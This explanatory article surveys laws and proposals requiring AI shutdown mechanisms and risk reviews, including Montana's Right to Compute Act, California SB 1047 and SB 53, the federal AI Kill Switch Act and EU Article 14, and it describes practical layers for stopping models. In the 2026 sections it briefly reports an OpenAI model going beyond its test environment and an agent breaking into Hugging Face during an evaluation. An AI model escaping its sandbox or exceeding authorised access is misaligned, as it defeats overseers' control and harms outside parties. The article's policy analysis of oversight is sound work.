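# Mandatory shutdown mechanisms and annual risk-management reviews for AI developers

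## The two requirements and the Montana bill that joined them

A mandatory shutdown mechanism is a legal duty to be able to switch an AI system off. Whoever bears the duty must have a tested way to stop the system and, if people relied on what it was running, staff who can take over the work. A risk-management policy is a written plan in which an organisation names the risks of its AI system, the measures against them and the people responsible. In an annual risk-management review, the organisation checks and documents whether the plan still fits the system, which may have changed a good deal in a year.

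Lawmakers have a practical reason to join the two requirements. A shutdown switch that nobody has tried for three years may fail, and the operators who knew how to run the plant by hand may have retired. A yearly review can catch both problems. Still, either requirement can stand alone, and legislators have proposed shutdown requirements for AI more often than they have enacted them. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, as now in force, imposes neither requirement, although the original bill would have imposed both and many summaries say the act does.

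### The basic terms

A developer trains an AI model and a deployer puts an AI system to use, though one company can do both. If a power company buys a model from a software firm and uses it to balance the load on a grid, the power company is the deployer and the firm that trained the model is the developer.

Training is the long computation, often on thousands of chips, in which a developer adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until its outputs are good enough. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference, and it needs far less hardware. An off-switch that stops inference leaves the weights in storage, and anyone who has a copy can start the model again. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. Copies run on other people's machines, where a switch in the developer's data centre has no effect. Frontier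 models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and laws usually identify them by the computing power or money used to train them.

Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), critical infrastructure means systems and assets so vital to the United States that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The same section lists 22 kinds of "critical infrastructure facility", and the Right to Compute Act relies on that list. The list includes power stations, substations, water treatment plants, dams, refineries, pipelines, mines, rail yards, prisons and cable-television lines, but not hospitals or banks. Montana's legislators wrote it in 2021 for a law on trespass, which helps explain the gaps.

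### Microsoft's safety brakes

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint published in May 2023, contained an early, prominent proposal to require off-switches where AI runs infrastructure. Microsoft wanted government to define a class of high-risk AI systems that control infrastructure such as the electrical grid, the water system and city traffic. Operators would have to build "safety brakes" into those systems, and government would ensure they tested the brakes regularly. The systems would run only in licensed data centres, so that there was a second brake outside the application.

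Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, added detail to the scheme in September 2023 in his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023) shifted responsibility for building the brakes from operators to developers. Deployers would test and monitor the systems and would have to prove that they could operate the brakes. Smith suggested that regulators start with highly capable systems that affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, run at least semi-autonomously and could do large-scale harm if they failed. He conceded that few systems had that kind of control in 2023, but he wanted work on the rules to begin before more of them did.

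His model was Elisha Otis's elevator brake, which catches the car if the cable fails. The comparison is apt historically, because cities wrote the brake into their building codes and people stopped worrying about elevators, but it leaves out an engineering problem. An elevator car stopped in its shaft is in a safe state, meaning that it does no further harm by staying there. A water plant whose controller has just stopped may not be in a safe state, because water keeps arriving and somebody has to decide where it goes. An off-switch for infrastructure therefore needs a fallback, whether a backup system, an earlier version or a manual procedure, that keeps the operation going without the AI.

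### Senate Bill 212, from introduction to enactment

Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican from Billings, introduced Senate Bill 212 in Montana on 24 January 2025. According to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, the bill came out of the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank on whose board he serves. The bill's main purpose was to restrain regulation. Under its central rule, now in force as section 2-10-204 in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), by the legislative-tracking firm MultiState, equated this rule with strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to a law.

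Section 4 of the introduced bill, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), by contrast imposed requirements on deployers of AI systems that controlled a critical infrastructure facility "in whole or in part". The deployer had to be able to disable the system's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". When carrying out a full shutdown, a term the bill did not define, the deployer had to consider the disruption that might follow. The deployer also had to "implement, annually review, and test" a risk-management policy containing a fallback mechanism and a redundancy and mitigation plan, so that the facility could keep operating without the AI.

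The clause was more careful than the phrase "kill switch" suggests, because most of it concerned what happens after a shutdown. It was also loose, since the bill did not specify how long a reasonable time was, and "annually" applied only to the review, which left the interval between tests open. The clause resembles Microsoft's proposal in its focus on infrastructure, human control and testing, but the bill cites no source, and the likeness may be coincidence. The bill did not adopt Microsoft's idea of licensed data centres, and licensing is what the right-to-compute movement exists to prevent.

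The clause lasted about a month. Zolnikov himself requested the amendment that removed it, and the text that the Montana Legislature's drafter prepared for him gives no reasons. According to *Senate Bill 212* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025), compiled for the news site Montana Free Press, the Senate's energy and technology committee heard the bill on 30 January and passed it with amendments on 25 February. The bill's second print replaced all three duties with a single, weaker one, and the wording of that duty did not change again before enactment.

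| Subject | Introduced bill, January 2025 | Amended bill, February 2025, and section 2-10-205, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system that controls a facility in whole or in part | Only a "critical" AI system that does so |
| Shutdown and return to human control | Deployer must be able to do both within a reasonable time | No duty |
| Disruption from a shutdown | Deployer must consider it | No duty |
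| Risk-management policy | Deployer must implement one | Deployer must develop a "reasonable" one after deploying the system |
| Content of the policy | Fallback mechanism; redundancy and mitigation plan | No fixed content; deployer must consider a recognised AI risk framework |
| Yearly review | Required | No duty |
| Testing | Required, at no stated interval | No duty |
| Federal plans | No provision | A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance |

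None of the yearly review or testing survived in the code. Section 2-10-205, which Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) prints in full, is two sentences long and contains no requirement for a review, a test, a fallback or a return to human control. Any of these could come back only through outside frameworks that a deployer must consider but need not follow, such as the AI risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

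The wording further weakens the remaining duty. The deployer must "develop" a policy, whereas the introduced bill used the word "implement". The deployer does this after the system is already running, and the section sets no deadline. A utility that already has a plan under federal requirements complies even if that plan does not mention AI. The section also cites "ISO/IEC 4200", which appears to be an error for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. The act that the Montana Legislature enrolled has no penalty clause, and the law firm Orrick lists no penalty on the *Montana* page of its tracker of AI laws.

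The act is also limited to "critical" AI systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in making one. It exempts narrow procedural tasks, cybersecurity tools and most chatbots, among other things. As MultiState pointed out, the act never defines a consequential decision. In other states' AI bills, the phrase usually refers to decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. The Montana act doesn't specify whether opening a dam's spillway would count.

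A less visible change, to the bill's examples of compelling government interests, may matter more in the long run. These interests are the grounds on which government may restrict computing. The introduced bill's first example was ensuring that AI-controlled infrastructure could be shut down and returned to human control. The enacted version's first example is a risk-management policy. The list is open-ended, so a city or state agency that wanted to require shutdown capability could still argue that its interest was compelling, but it could no longer cite an example in the statute.

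The Senate passed the amended bill 50–0 on 1 March. The House passed it 61–38 on 28 March, with only three Democrats in favour, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April. Both votes came after the shutdown requirement had been removed, so they don't show what legislators thought of it. Pluribus News reported that both chambers also unanimously passed a bill that session against a different kind of "kill switch". With some exceptions, it barred anyone from remotely disabling a car or electronic device without a court order or warrant. Legislators can consistently support a switch controlled by the owner and oppose one controlled by someone else, but an AI shutdown law has to specify who controls the switch.

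### How the dropped clause became "the law"

Five days after the signing, the right-to-compute movement issued a press release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy published as *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025). According to the release, the act "mandates two essential safeguards", a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk-management review. The release describes both in quotation marks, but the quoted words match neither the introduced bill nor the enrolled act. It also quotes the right to compute with a limit to "public health or safety" that the final text lacks, so its writers probably worked from an early print of the bill.

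The error spread to an article on westernmt.news, *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act*, which listed a shutdown mechanism and "compulsory annual risk management reviews" among the new law's safeguards. The compliance vendor Captain Compliance tells readers that anyone using AI to control a power grid or water system needs a kill switch and annual safety reviews. Other pages are only out of date. Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)* (2025) lists the shutdown version as "under deliberation", and the heading on Olness and Dietrich's page still describes a bill "requiring shutdowns". MultiState, however, reported the removal within about a week of the signing, and Orrick's entry gives the enacted duty correctly. The mistake matters because a legislator elsewhere could cite Montana as proof that both duties can become law, or that infrastructure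 operators already comply with them, when the evidence is only a draft of the bill.

### Deployers or developers

What a law can reasonably require depends on whether it regulates developers or deployers. Every version of SB 212 placed its infrastructure duty on the deployer, which the act defines as anyone who "utilizes" an AI system. The best-known shutdown proposals, California's SB 1047 (which the governor vetoed in 2024) and the federal AI Kill Switch Act (a July 2026 bill), apply to developers.

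A water utility can cut the link between a model and its pumps, keep the manual controls in working order and train its staff to use them. Its engineers know which valve must close before which pump stops. But the utility cannot stop the same model from running at another utility, and it cannot halt training. If it rents the model over the internet, it never holds the weights. The developer can halt training and shut down the copies on its own servers, but it cannot run a treatment plant and may not know that a customer has connected its model to one. If it shuts the model down everywhere, every deployer needs its own fallback at the same moment.

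A shutdown duty on deployers still works when a model's weights are open, because a utility that has downloaded the model can disconnect its own copy. The developer has no way to reach that copy. Smith's 2023 scheme assigned tasks to both parties. Montana's bill, as introduced, included only the deployer's, which was enough for its purpose of keeping a dam or substation running. It would not have addressed harm that a model caused outside a listed facility.

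### Right-to-compute bills in other states

The Montana bill spread beyond the state in its amended form. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, offers a *Right to Compute Act* that repeats much of the enacted Montana law but omits the infrastructure section. The model act mentions a risk-management policy only as an example of a compelling government interest and places no obligations on deployers.

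South Carolina's *Right to Compute Act* (H. 4657, 2025), which was in a House committee in January 2026, copies Montana's enacted duty almost word for word, including the doubtful "ISO/IEC 4200". The same number appears in the version of Ohio's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* (H.B. 392) that a House committee reported. Ohio's version of the duty is somewhat stricter than Montana's. The operator must "implement" its policy before deployment or within a reasonable period afterward, and the policy must conform to a recognised framework. Neither bill has a shutdown clause or a yearly review.

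New Hampshire has considered two right-to-compute measures. The House killed a constitutional amendment that briefly stated the right and placed no duties on infrastructure operators. A later bill, HB 1124, builds on the ALEC model, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*. The New Hampshire General Court's docket for *relative to the right to compute* (2026) shows that the bill passed the House in March 2026 and that the Senate sent it to interim study in May. Arizona enacted a law in 2025, but MultiState describes it as only barring local governments from restricting the computing that people do at home.

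Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US* reports critics' warnings that these laws may mainly benefit large corporations by limiting what states and towns can regulate. The right to compute did not require Montana to drop its shutdown clause, though the loss may seem to support the critics. Zolnikov's original bill included both a broad right to compute and a duty to switch off. In *Right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault argue for such laws on behalf of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of AI, but they accept that states can require "human override mechanisms" where AI runs critical infrastructure. They also say that the leading laws and bills require human oversight and cite Montana's as an example, although its text contains no such requirement.

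### The return of the question in 2026

The behaviour of frontier models revived the matter in 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, after reports that an OpenAI model had gone beyond its cybersecurity test environment. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* connects that episode with the bill. According to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, a news report that Lieu's office reposted, he argued that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as executing financial transactions or controlling transport systems. The same report quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who had told the BBC a month earlier that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". Clark was describing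 AI development as a whole, whereas Microsoft had used the image of a brake for machinery that AI might one day control. In Clark's case there is no plant to hand back to its operators, and a shutdown may mean stopping a model with millions of users.

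## What the law says must be stopped

Shutting down an AI can mean halting a training run, switching off every copy of a model, cutting off one customer or stopping a single machine on a hospital ward. Each of these appears in at least one bill or law, but legislators disagree about who must be able to do it. California's SB 1047 and the federal AI Kill Switch Act select systems mainly by training cost, while the European Union's AI Act selects them by purpose. Neither American bill is law. The EU has enacted its rule, but companies don't have to comply before December 2027.

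### The definition in SB 1047

The California legislature passed SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The final text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), defines a "full shutdown" as the "cessation of operation" of a covered model's training, a covered model that the developer controls, and all "covered model derivatives" that the developer controls.

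A covered model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetical steps) at a cost of more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model of the day. Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and fine-tuned copies, which were trained a little further on extra data. The committee counted exact copies because an earlier draft exempted derivatives from most duties, so a developer could have avoided those duties by copying its model onto a second set of machines.

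Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a shutdown "promptly." This timing matters because a law that regulated only released products would not cover a model in training. The developer also had to describe, in a written safety protocol, the conditions under which it would use this capability.

SB 1047 required a developer that shut a model down to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It did not require customers to tell the developer that they had connected its model to a pump or a substation. Montana's bill later gave deployers, who would have known their own plants, a similar duty to consider this risk.

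The bill also required owners of very large data centres to be able to promptly shut down any machines a customer was using to train or run models, once that customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. This shutdown would have worked without the developer's cooperation, which could help if the developer had lost control of its systems or refused to act. The requirement resembles Microsoft's idea of a second brake in the data centre, but it adds nothing where the developer owns the data centre.

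### Open-weight models

The words "controlled by a developer" came out of a dispute over open-weight models. The draft of early June 2024 covered every copy "on all computers and storage devices" held by the developer or a data-centre operator. It exempted models obtained under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated. That roughly describes the standard public licences under which developers publish weights, though the wording does not make this obvious.

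The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from releasing weights at all. It wanted users who intended harm to be liable instead. It also said the licence exception was hard to interpret, a criticism that has some merit.

The committee rewrote the definition of a full shutdown. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a developer could now put the switch in the hardware that trained or ran the model, and that derivatives outside the developer's control no longer counted. It said open-source users could "rest easy", because the models they downloaded "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The new definition had two flaws, which the legislature corrected before the final vote. It counted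 stopping "any" of the listed things as a full shutdown, so stopping one might have been enough. It also covered only derivatives under the developer's control, but didn't apply the same limit to the original model.

These changes answered the objection about kill switches by dropping the shutdown requirement for copies the developer no longer controlled. Nobody else can recall those copies either. The bill never defined "controlled". Copies on rented servers would probably have counted as controlled and a stolen copy probably would not, although the developer would have had to report the theft as a safety incident.

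The objection about liability still applied, because a separate clause prohibited a developer from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties. That clause also covered derivatives outside the developer's control. A company that published its weights would not have needed a shutdown switch for downloaded copies, but it would have had to consider more carefully what others might do with them. Supporters could argue that an irreversible release calls for more care beforehand. Opponents thought the clause made publishing weights legally riskier than keeping them private, whatever the model's benefits.

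### The governor's reasons

Newsom's veto message did not single out the shutdown clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, quotes the message at length. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

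His argument supports a shutdown duty based on how a system is used rather than on its size. This works well for a water plant, where a small model can do as much damage as a large one. It works less well for a model that begins to act against its developer's instructions during training or internal testing, when it has no use that a regulator could classify as high-risk. SB 1047 covered that case, which a rule based on use would miss.

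### From a duty to a disclosure

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill about transparency. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed, and Wiener accepted, an amendment that would have required large developers to state in their published safety protocols whether they could promptly shut down the copies of their models that they owned and controlled. A developer could have complied by answering no, and the committee stressed the contrast with SB 1047. It limited the disclosure to models still under the developer's control, reasoning that nobody can fully shut down an open-weight model.

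Requiring companies to say whether they had a shutdown mechanism would have been somewhat useful, even when the answer was no, because insurers, customers and legislators would have learned which companies had one. SB 53 penalises false statements about risk management, but a company could still have reported a mechanism it had never tested.

The shutdown disclosure did not become law. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in the AI-law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to describe how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". Developers may mention shutdown there but do not have to. A second committee analysis that September, the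 California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), listed the main concessions to the bill's opponents, including simpler disclosure requirements and the removal of independent audits. It gave no specific reason for dropping the shutdown question.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The federal bill, H.R. 9917, divides a shutdown into several abilities. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsor's copy dated ten days before introduction, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write a rule requiring covered companies to be able to do four things:

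- stop inference;
- terminate user access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down.

A company can end user access for every customer while still running the model internally, for instance as an agent that writes code. If the company stops inference on a copy of the model, that copy produces no output for anyone. Suspending a single account is suitable when one customer is using the model to attack computer networks and millions of others are not.

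The bill doesn't define the fourth ability, so it isn't clear what "shut down" adds once inference has stopped. The term could include halting a training run, but the bill never mentions training. A company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the weights, so a shutdown doesn't mean deleting them.

In writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated scheme in which the response depends on how severe and immediate the risk is. The company might slow inference, limit users' access, reduce the system's computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It might also move an operation that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure as well.

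Lieu defends the graduated approach with an episode from June 2026. The Commerce Department concluded that the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were inadequate and issued an export-control directive, and the models went offline. Lieu complains that the government had no option between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world". The episode supports his case for intermediate steps, but his bill would only require the Secretary to consider them. A rule that required only the four basic abilities would satisfy the bill.

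The fallback, which the Secretary need only consider, has the same weakness. It would also depend on customers keeping their own manual controls in working order, which the bill does not require. The Secretary would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards, but these would not be due until 180 days after enactment, three months after the mandatory rule.

### Which companies the federal bill covers

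The law covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates it, and offers it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

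Lieu's office describes this as a duty on developers, and the company will usually be a developer. But the definition does not require the company to have trained the model, so a cloud company that earned enough by hosting another firm's model could also be covered.

If "such technology" in the revenue test means a particular model, the operator of a model released in March 2027 would have no duty during its first months on the market, because the model would have earned nothing in 2026. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting the developer's total revenue. The federal bill's wording might cover a whole family of models, but it does not clearly do so.

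The Secretary could fix the definitions through updates, which the bill requires by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. In each update, the Secretary must weigh the burden on small businesses, the need to cover capabilities that matter to national security, and how developers make their weights available. Yearly updates partly meet Newsom's demand that regulation keep pace with the technology. They also give one official considerable power over who is regulated, and a company just below a threshold could not be sure of staying below it the following year.

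Another gap concerns models that are still being tested. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might not cover this breach, because it applies to systems offered to third parties and its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's faults. The testing exclusion arguably would not apply, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a test that has reached another company's computers is no longer in one. But the company would still have to offer the system to third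 parties for the bill to cover it. SB 1047 had no such gap for models above its threshold, because its duty began before training.

In late November 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the Congress ended in January. If it did not pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it.

The AI Emergency Button Act is a separate Senate measure by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted it among three AI bills that senators did not expect to advance. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and did not get it, as The Express Tribune reported on 17 September 2026 in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*. The failure shows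 that at least one senator objected, but it is weak evidence of how a full vote would go.

### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to what Newsom had asked for. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which the act identifies mostly by use, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing, the safety of critical infrastructure and the triage of emergency patients. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, must design it so that people can oversee it. Under paragraph 4(e), those people must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

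The safe-state requirement is the most useful part of the clause, and neither SB 1047 nor H.R. 9917 has an equivalent. The provider must work out in advance what condition the system should be in once it has stopped. For a robot arm, that may mean holding still rather than dropping its load. The provider need only enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate". The duty also applies to one system in one place, so the provider need not be able to stop every copy of the underlying model, and the article does not cover training. The act regulates the most powerful general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which requires risk assessment and incident reporting but does not require a stop button.

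The duty was originally to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices. Amendments agreed in 2026 in the digital omnibus package postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, a category that includes parts of health care and energy supply, must have people manage and supervise it. Developers of models above a computing threshold must assess and reduce risks and have a system for responding to safety incidents. The act does not expressly require an off-switch in either case, though a company would find it hard to supervise AI that it could not stop.

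China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, contain a narrower duty to stop. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it and must correct the model. If a customer uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must take steps such as restricting, suspending or ending that customer's access. This is close to the account suspension in H.R. 9917, but its purpose is to control content and conduct. The measures do not require providers to be able to shut down the whole model.

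| Text | Status, December 2026 | Who must be able to stop the system | Systems covered | What must stop | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developer; owners of very large data centres, for customers' machines | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Training, the model and its derivatives | Copies the developer does not control |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | Clause dropped before enactment | Nobody; developer states whether it can | Models of developers above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in revenue | Copies the developer owns and controls | Any duty to have the ability |
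| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | In a House committee | Company that operates the system and offers it to others | Systems above $100 million of computing, with $500 million in revenue the year before | Inference, user access, particular accounts, the system | Unreleased models; no mention of training |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Enacted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | People overseeing the system, by means the provider designs | High-risk uses | The individual system, in a safe state | Training; uses that are not high-risk |
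| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | No express duty | High-impact AI; models above a computing threshold | Nothing specified | An off-switch |
| China's generative AI measures | In force | Provider of a public service | Generative AI offered to the public | Illegal output; offending customers' access | The model as a whole; internal use |

### A hospital with its own copy

Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers to sort emergency patients by urgency, and the tool begins to rank chest pain below sprained ankles. The hospital can switch off the server, but laws differ on whether anyone has a duty to be ready to do so.

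SB 1047 would not have required anyone to have a shutdown mechanism for the hospital's copy of the model. The developer does not control that copy, and the hospital would have counted as a developer only if it had fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. No hospital's server room comes near meeting the bill's definition of a computing cluster. The July draft of SB 53 would not have required the developer even to mention the copy. Montana's dropped clause would not have covered it either, because hospitals are not on the state's list of critical infrastructure facilities.

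The federal bill is less clear. The hospital is outside it, since it does not earn $500 million from a triage tool. A developer that publishes weights and sells no hosted service is probably outside it too. But a developer that publishes a model's weights and also earns $500 million from hosting that model would have to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity". Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not limit this to copies under the company's control. A literal reading could include the hospital's copy, which the developer cannot stop. The Secretary would presumably exclude such copies by rule, as the sponsors seem to have had other models in mind. In August 2026 Lieu justified the bill's urgency by pointing to "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers do not release the weights (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*,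 2026).

In the EU, the hospital's duty will depend on what it does with the model. Emergency triage is a high-risk use, and the act's exemption for open-source software does not cover high-risk systems. If the hospital bought the triage tool from a software firm, the firm must design a way to stop it, and the hospital must assign trained people with the authority to do so. If the hospital built the tool itself from the downloaded model, it is the provider and must do both. In either case, the company that trained the model does not have to be able to stop the tool. If the hospital used the same model only to copyedit its newsletters, Article 14 would not apply.

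China's measures do not cover a tool that an organisation uses only internally. South Korea's act would require human supervision if the hospital counted as an AI business rather than a user of someone else's product. Which of these it is would be debatable if it had assembled the tool itself.

If the hospital instead rents the model over the internet, the company that hosts it controls the copy. SB 1047 would have required a developer with that control to be able to stop the model, and so would H.R. 9917 if the company met the revenue test. If the company shut the model down completely, the hospital would lose its triage tool at the same time as every other customer lost access. Neither bill would have required the hospital to have nurses ready to take over the queue.

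## How an AI model is switched off in practice

Most customers reach a frontier model over the internet. Their software sends text to the developer's programming interface, or API, along with a key that identifies the account. The developer's servers check the key, screen the text with filters and pass it to one of many identical copies of the model, each running on its own group of chips. The output passes through more filters before it reaches the customer. The developer can interrupt the service at any of these steps, and blocking a key affects far fewer people than stopping the chips.

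### Deployment corrections

The graduated scheme in H.R. 9917, a bill still before the U.S. House of Representatives, is called a "deployment-corrections framework". The name goes back to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

Developers test a model before release, but tests don't find every danger, and users later make the model more capable, for instance by connecting it to other software. O'Brien and colleagues therefore borrowed an approach from cybersecurity, where companies plan how to contain intrusions they fail to prevent. They described five kinds of correction, which a developer can combine: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on its uses, and shutdown. The milder corrections matter because a company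 will be slow to act if its only option is to cut off everybody.

The table sets out the layers at which someone can stop a model, from the narrowest to the widest.

| Layer | Who holds the switch | What stops | What keeps running | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | Developer, or the company that runs the product | One customer's access | The model, for everyone else | Small, unless the account belongs to an app with many users |
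| One capability | Developer | One function, such as web browsing | The rest of the model | Legitimate users lose the function too |
| One product | Company that runs the product | One app or service | The same model in other products | The product's customers need a substitute |
| All inference at the developer | Developer | Every copy on the developer's servers | Partners' copies; training | All direct customers lose access at once |
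| Copies at cloud partners | The partner | The partner's service | Copies elsewhere | The partner's customers lose access |
| Training runs | Developer | Further changes to the weights | Copies already in service | None at first; later releases slip |
| Power to the machines | Data-centre operator | Everything on those machines | Copies elsewhere; weights in storage | Unrelated customers may lose service too |

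### Accounts, capabilities and products

Blocking an account takes little effort, but the developer has to know whom it is blocking. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can identify paying customers more easily than the people who use an app built on the model. If someone misuses the model through a homework app, the developer may see only the app's API key. It must then either ask the app's owner to find the culprit or cut off everyone who uses the app.

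The paper also recommends an "allowlist" of approved customers who keep their access when others lose it. A developer that had already listed ambulance dispatchers could close its service to the public and keep it running for them.

Limiting use is a middle option between blocking a model and providing full service. The paper gives a hypothetical example in which a company raises the number of requests that customers can make each hour. The higher limit lets users run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some of these agents are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy firms. It contacts the safety-critical customers it had failed to approve in advance and helps them switch to other systems. It lifts the limit several months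 later. Until then, ordinary customers keep their access but have a slower service.

A developer can quickly restrict a capability by disabling a tool, filtering outputs or reducing how much text the model can process at once. Retraining the model takes longer and may achieve less than it seems to, since the usual methods steer a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability. A filter that blocks malicious code will probably also obstruct some security researchers who study it.

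Withdrawing a product can leave the underlying technology in use elsewhere. OpenAI took down a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate, but kept its other services running. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that few customers could have come to depend on either in that time. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on.

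### All inference, partners' copies, training and power

A developer can stop all inference on its own servers by no longer sending requests to the model or by ending the programs that run it. This is technically simple, but all customers lose access at once. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could cause deaths or serious economic damage, and that customers may leave for a competitor. Sending requests to an earlier version reduces the disruption, provided that version does not have the same fault. A developer that can't tell whether earlier versions share the fault may have to withdraw several of them.

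Some cloud companies only pass requests on to the developer, so their service stops when the developer's does. Others run a copy of the weights on their own servers, so the developer depends on them to shut it down. The paper asks developers to record who can use each model, how they can use it, and where every copy runs, and to agree on shutdown procedures with the hosts beforehand. Without such a record, a developer could believe it had stopped a model that was still serving another company's customers.

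A training run needs its own switch, because closing the public service does not stop it. Training software normally saves the weights at intervals, so an interruption loses only the work since the last save. Customers notice nothing at first, but the developer pays for expensive chips that sit idle, and its next model arrives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote mainly about models already in use, but in one of their scenarios the developer also cancels planned fine-tuning runs.

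Cutting the power is the bluntest of these measures. Large data centres have batteries and generators, so the machines may keep running after a utility cuts the grid connection, and in practice the operator has to shut off the power. This may also stop other customers' work on the same equipment. The weights survive a loss of power, and the paper calls the further step of deleting them decommissioning.

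### Preparing to use the switches

Much of O'Brien and colleagues' advice is about what a developer should do before anything goes wrong. The developer should work out how its model could cause a catastrophe and set thresholds for action. In one example, the threshold is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company then calls an emergency meeting, keeps safety-critical customers on the model and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. A written plan should name the people in the response team and the decisions each can make, and staff should train for the most likely and the worst events.

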